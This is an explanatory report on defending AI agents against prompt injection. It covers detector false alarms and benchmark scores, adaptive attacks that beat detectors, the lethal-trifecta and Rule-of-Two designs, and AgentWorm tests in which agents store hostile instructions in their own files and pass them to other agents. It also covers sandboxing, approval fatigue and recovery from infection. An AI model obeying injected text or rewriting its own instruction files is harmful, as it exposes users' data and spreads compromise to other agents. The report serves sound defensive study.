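### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents read one million inputs, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

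The share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are malicious, t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here π is only 0.001%, so f matters far more than t. Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, while raising t from 99% to 100% would catch an average of 0.1 more attacks.

A second check with the same error rates can help a lot if the system raises an alarm only when both checks flag an input.

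| Illustrative system | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks | 9.8 | 100 | 8.9% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Two checks are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Two detectors that look for suspicious wording are unlikely to be independent, because a security newsletter quoting an attack could trigger both. A check on the agent's actions would probably make different mistakes, since summarising the newsletter involves no suspicious action.

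Adding more scanners can also leave a defender unsure which one to believe. Appel, Tomlinson and Paz (2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. All three flagged only 0.69% of the skills, or about 465. Reviewing only those 465 would be manageable, but the study didn't try to estimate how many skills were malicious, so it can't show how many malicious skills this approach would miss.

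Data from a working browser agent show a similar problem with false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 1.09 million web pages that a classifier had flagged or that matched suspicious patterns. Three leading models then judged each page twice, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) were judged to be attacks in at least four of the six votes. The vote may have missed some real attacks, but unless it was badly wrong, most of the flagged pages were harmless.

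### How well injection detectors perform

A detector's published score can be a poor guide to how well it will work in an agent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to get outputs known to be harmless, and then added attacks. Liu compared the results with those on BIPIA, an older set of attacks in emails, tables and code answers.

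The table shows how many attacks five of the detectors caught when Liu set each to allow 1% false positives. The last column gives the false-positive rates at the detectors' normal settings.

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Harmless outputs flagged at normal settings (AgentDojo / τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% / 11.0% |
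| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% / 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% / 46.2% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Its developers had also trained it on most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest, so that training didn't help. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks but looked like tool outputs. A buyer should therefore test a detector on outputs from their own agent.

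False alarms can make an agent unusable. PIGuard flagged an ordinary message confirming a password change, and at its normal setting it would have interrupted 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. Even if only 1% of harmless tool outputs trigger a false alarm, an agent that reads 50 of them in a task has a 39% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

Detectors are especially likely to raise false alarms on harmless text about security. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. None of the three detectors trained for the study reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts, at any threshold. The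 prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate should be lower for everyday text.

*PromptSleuth* (2025), an earlier comparison of eight defences, found a similar trade-off. The most balanced defence wrongly flagged 12% of harmless inputs and missed 35% of attacks, while another raised no false alarms but missed every attack.

Larger models don't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of these models but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its F1 was lower. A small detector that the researchers trained beat all sixteen on F1, flagged 1% to 7% of harmless pages and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, and Liu's results suggest it could do worse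 on pages from other sources.

A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page in a separate test. An agent's own model is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check that can block the page.

There is less public evidence about products that monitor what agents do. CrowdStrike's test covered only one worm, SANDWORM_MODE, and Liu had to leave out closed commercial detectors.

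### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, but in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers revise their text after each failure. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against detectors from Protect AI and Meta and against Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. But people in a contest with more than 500 participants also found hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors.

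Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful. A detector strict enough to flag them would also raise many more false alarms on ordinary messages. Combining several detectors did not solve this problem.

Chen and colleagues found that injections copied from real websites succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. When an automated attacker could revise the injections, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a setting, succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 8% of the time.

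When attackers adapt, the base-rate problem gets worse because detectors catch fewer attacks but raise just as many false alarms. In the earlier illustration, if attackers could evade the single detector 90% of the time, it would catch one attack instead of ten and still raise 10,000 false alarms. Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

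## Containing and removing an infection

Detectors miss attacks, so some defences have to work after a model has accepted a hostile instruction. They can stop the agent from sending out data, saving the instruction for later or passing it on. A defence that blocks one of these actions may not block the others.

### The three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, whatever the model does. Willison considers filters said to catch 95% of attacks inadequate, because in web security that rate is "very much a failing grade".

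Users often create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, but a single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. An agent should meet at most two of the conditions in any one session, and an agent that needs all three should work under supervision. Meta also widens the third condition to include changing anything, such as deleting a file, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. The table applies the rule to an email assistant, as Meta does, and adds the drawbacks of each choice.

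| Condition removed | How | What the user loses | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers, such as new customers | Write from a trusted sender's stolen account |
| Private data | The assistant has no access to the real mailbox | Searches of old mail, and replies that draw on it | Send spam through the assistant |
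| Outside communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Automatic replies to new people | Distort summaries, or mislead trusted recipients |

Lists of trusted people work better against data theft than against worms. A worm like Morris II arrives from a colleague's infected assistant and moves on to other colleagues, all of whom may be on the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns about letting an assistant send mail within a company without review. No data would leave the company, but an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert.

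Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that outside communication is usually the easiest condition to remove. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering individual ChatGPT users an optional setting that restricts it. The setting, described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, disables agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Willison likes the setting because it doesn't rely on an AI model that an attacker could fool, but he infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect users well against a determined data thief.

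Lockdown Mode interrupts data theft but does not prevent infection. Hostile text in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and the setting leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged. A planted memory like the one in SpAIware could therefore remain and become dangerous again when the user turns the setting off, which ChatGPT allows for a single chat.

### Designs that keep all three conditions

To be of much use, an email assistant must be able to read strangers' mail, search the mailbox and send replies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* examines ways to keep these abilities while preventing hostile text from determining the agent's actions.

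One way to contain an infection is to have the assistant commit to a plan before it reads any mail. If the user asks for a reply to one message, the plan might be to read that message, search for the requested information and send one email. Hostile text in the message then can't add a step, such as deleting the inbox. This takes away little usefulness, because an email assistant rarely needs to follow instructions in a stranger's message. But the text can still influence what the assistant searches for, what it writes and perhaps who receives the email.

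Another design uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and drafts a reply, and the main model passes the draft along without reading it, so the main model is never exposed to hostile text in the email. But the attacker may still get the quarantined model to put private information in the draft, or a new prompt injection that could infect the recipient's assistant.

### AgentWorm's defence tests

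Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against AgentWorm, using four of their five models. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials.

The first defenses were written safety rules taken from advice that OpenClaw users share. The mildest set required the agent to be careful with links and outside actions. The next set also required it to treat outside content as data, never as instructions. The strictest set also prohibited the agent from changing its own instruction files in response to a message, web page or skill.

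| Written rules | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside content is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Instruction files protected | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Only the strictest rules clearly helped. The paper reports 180 trials in total, and every rate for a single route is a multiple of 5%, so there were apparently 20 trials per route and 60 for each set of rules. If so, the fall from 65% to 55% could be due to chance, and the difference between 55% and 53% is a single trial. The apparent rise for skills, from 65% to 75%, would be two trials.

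Zhang and colleagues found that in most of the failures they examined, the model had read the safety rule and the hostile instruction in the same file, given them equal authority, and followed the one with more specific steps. This explains why infected agents stay infected, but not why they let the hostile instruction into the file.

A short warning worked much better for Papadopoulos and colleagues, but they tested different attacks and mostly different models. Written rules take very little effort to add, but an operator can't assume a rule that worked in one experiment will work against another attack.

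Next, the researchers either limited agents to a short list of read-only commands or disabled commands altogether. The two restrictions had the same effect on these attacks. Finally, the researchers turned on OpenClaw's sandbox.

| Defence | Hostile text persisted | Harmful action ran | Infection passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

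Command restrictions stopped the harmful action but hardly affected the infection, because OpenClaw agents edit files with a separate tool. Most of the agents therefore still carried the infection without performing the harmful action. The official success rate fell to zero because it counts only attacks that complete all three stages.

A carrier can infect unrestricted agents, and it can become harmful itself as soon as its owner relaxes the restrictions. Zhang and colleagues add that a harmful action that needs no command would get past this defence. Their example is fetching an attacker's orders, although the version in this test did use a command.

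### Why the sandbox reduced every stage to zero

The sandbox confines the agent's tools, including the one that edits files, to a container with its own file system. An infected agent can write any file there, but the next session loads the original instruction file from the host computer. This works regardless of how persuasive the hostile text is or which model reads it. AgentWorm also needs its stored rule to infect others in later conversations, so blocking persistence also stopped its spread.

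Zha and Wang stopped an agent from writing files and found that a worm that spreads immediately might not need a stored rule. Containment therefore requires both a sandbox that prevents lasting changes and limits on whom the agent can contact.

The zero also depends on how the owner sets up the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* lists three options. By default, sandboxed tools can't see the agent's real workspace, which holds its instruction files. The owner can also let them read it, or both read and change it. The last option would let an infected agent make its changes permanent. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and a flaw in the container software could let malicious code escape.

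The word "sandbox" also means different things in different products. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) are outside it. If hostile text got Claude to save a copy of it with a file tool, the sandbox would therefore not block the write.

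Isolation removes much of what people want from a personal assistant that works unattended. An agent that can't save changes can't remember a new preference, update its task list or edit the user's real files. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, sandboxed tools also have no network access by default, and the default tool list excludes the browser and scheduled tasks.

OpenClaw lets a sandboxed agent edit a private copy of a software project that doesn't contain the host's credentials. Publishing the accepted changes is a separate step. This preserves useful work, but someone still has to check the changes for hostile configuration files like those Miasma added.

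### How many people use the sandbox

To find out whether people turn these controls on, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that GitHub had publicly indexed on 27 April 2026. They found 104, including 14 active deployments and 36 backups of configurations that people had used. None of these 50 enabled the sandbox or restricted commands.

However, the gateway through which people connect to the agent required authentication in 29 of the 36 backups and two of the 14 active deployments. Authentication keeps strangers from taking over the connection, but AgentWorm arrives in a conversation or page that the agent already has permission to read.

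The sample is too small to establish that nobody uses the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 9.7% for the backups, and the same method gives 0% to 23% for the 14 deployments. Both ranges assume a random sample, but a company that protects its agent carefully may be less likely to publish its settings.

The researchers also examined 393 community templates for the file that sets an agent's personality and limits. They found some security advice in 177, but they give three figures for how many protect the agent's own configuration: "fewer than 5", "fewer than 2%" and "zero". All three suggest that such rules are very rare, but the exact count is unclear.

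The defaults probably explain much of this. OpenClaw describes its standard setup as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, with the sandbox off and commands running on the host without prompts. Stricter controls can also be tiresome. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before going back to a weaker setting. Zhang and colleagues recommend enabling the sandbox by default.

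### The re-entry defence

Zha and Wang propose a defence called RTW-A, which lets an agent keep files and memories but controls how they return to the context window. It uses ordinary software outside the model to interrupt their three-step attack, in which the agent saves hostile text, reloads it and acts on it.

The software labels outside text as tainted, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. What happens next depends on where the text is:

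- The agent can't change its main instruction files while it is running. Only an administrator can, through a trusted channel such as a signed update.
- The agent can write ordinary files, and local programs can check them, but the software won't load a tainted file into the context window while the agent can take high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a holding area. The software accepts one only if it has an approved format and source and stays within limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. The model can propose a memory but can't approve it.
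- After reading outside text for the first time, the agent can summarise or classify it. It can't send messages or run commands unless someone approves, the software clears the context window, or a check outside the model clears the text.

After the agent reads the supplier's email from the earlier example, it can save a summary to a file but can't forward anything. A new session restores its permissions, but the software blocks the tainted summary from being loaded in that session.

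Zha and Wang prove that hostile text cannot complete the whole sequence if certain conditions hold. The software must check every relevant read and every high-risk action, and the labels must survive restarts and file renames. The system must start from files known to be clean, and the model must never be able to remove a label. The defence doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker.

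The proof assumes that the software refuses every high-risk action after the agent has read untrusted text, but the design also lets a person approve such actions. If that person approves a harmful one, the guarantee no longer applies.

In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked all the attacks that Zha and Wang demonstrated. They report that the agents could still do their normal work, but don't give the number of trials, how often the defence blocked a legitimate action, or how much it slowed the agents down. The restrictions would probably affect an email assistant all the time, since its job is to send messages after reading other people's.

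The memory rules also have a drawback, because they reject free-form instructions for the future, which users may want an agent to remember. If an agent can reach files without going through a central program, the operating system or a container would need to provide extra protection.

### Familiar security controls, adapted for agents

Most of these measures have counterparts on ordinary computers, though they often have to cover text as well as code.

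| Control on ordinary computers | Version for agents | Stage it mainly interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Separate limits on files, tools, websites and credentials | Theft and other harm |
| Signed software | Signed and reviewed skills with limited permissions | Initial access |
| Protected system files | Instruction files and shared skills that the agent can't change | Persistence |
| Separate networks | Limits on connections and on message channels | Spread and remote control |

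Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. OpenAI lets Codex users define reusable profiles that limit which files the agent can read or change and which domains it can contact. Credentials can sometimes be kept out of the agent's reach. Docker (2026), which makes software for running programs in isolation, describes a network proxy that adds a secret key to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox. Hostile text can't make the agent reveal a key it doesn't have, but it might still make the agent misuse the service the key unlocks.

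Zhang and colleagues recommend compulsory scanning of skills, signatures from their publishers and a sandbox with specific permissions. A signature could have exposed the altered Claude Code extension if Cursor's editor had checked it against Anthropic's own key. Permissions still matter for a signed skill because its publisher may be malicious.

By default, Docker gives sandboxed agents read-only access to a shared collection of skills. But if one sandbox has permission to change the collection, the others may load its changes even with read-only access, so an infection in that sandbox could reach them all.

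Network separation has a similar gap, because a company can put two agents on different networks and still connect them through the same chat channel. For agents that exchange text, the network boundary also depends on which people and agents they can message.

### Approval fatigue

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports usage data and an experiment, suggests that people do this badly when the software asks too often. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that figure alone doesn't show carelessness because most prompts concern harmless commands.

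A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with real projects, since the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but this less easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

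Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that 11% still got through. He also doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious package if the project's own instructions to the agent include running it.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attackers had also developed their injections against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to these models or to the classifier. The AI Now Institute's attack worked in auto mode, though against a different Claude model.

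Asking people fewer, more important questions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the higher rate suggests that people are reading the plans.

### Removing an infection

To begin recovery, the owner should isolate the agent by disconnecting its network and message channels and stopping its scheduled tasks, rather than ask the agent to clean itself. Restarting the agent is a poor first step because a stored instruction can trigger the harmful action again.

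Before changing anything, investigators should copy the instruction files, memory, skills, settings, messages and logs. They may need these to work out when the infection began and what it reached. They should also export the current context window, if the software allows it, before closing the session, because the window may contain the only copy of the text that started the attack.

The owner then needs to revoke every credential the agent could have read, including those with no sign of misuse. Doing this from a clean computer is safest, because malicious code on the infected one could steal the replacement credentials. Changing passwords may not be enough, because an old access token can stay valid, as one did in the Miasma case.

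Restoring a trusted state requires a copy from before the infection. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups, but a backup made after the infection would restore the hostile text too. A signed set of clean instruction files, like the one Zha and Wang's defence starts from, is easier to trust. Memory is harder to restore, because there may be later copies of a planted entry. If malicious code ran on the computer, the owner should rebuild the computer.

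Some files affect more than one session. The Hermes agent, for instance, keeps one personality file for the whole machine, so a hostile change to that file influences every session. The owner also has to remove or block the email, web page or skill that caused the infection, or the restored agent may read it again.

Finally, the owner has to check every agent that received messages, files or skills from the infected one since the earliest likely date of infection. Infected agents can behave normally, so it is better to compare their stored files with clean copies than to watch what they do. The agents should stay disconnected from each other until all are clean, because otherwise they may reinfect one another faster than people can clean them.
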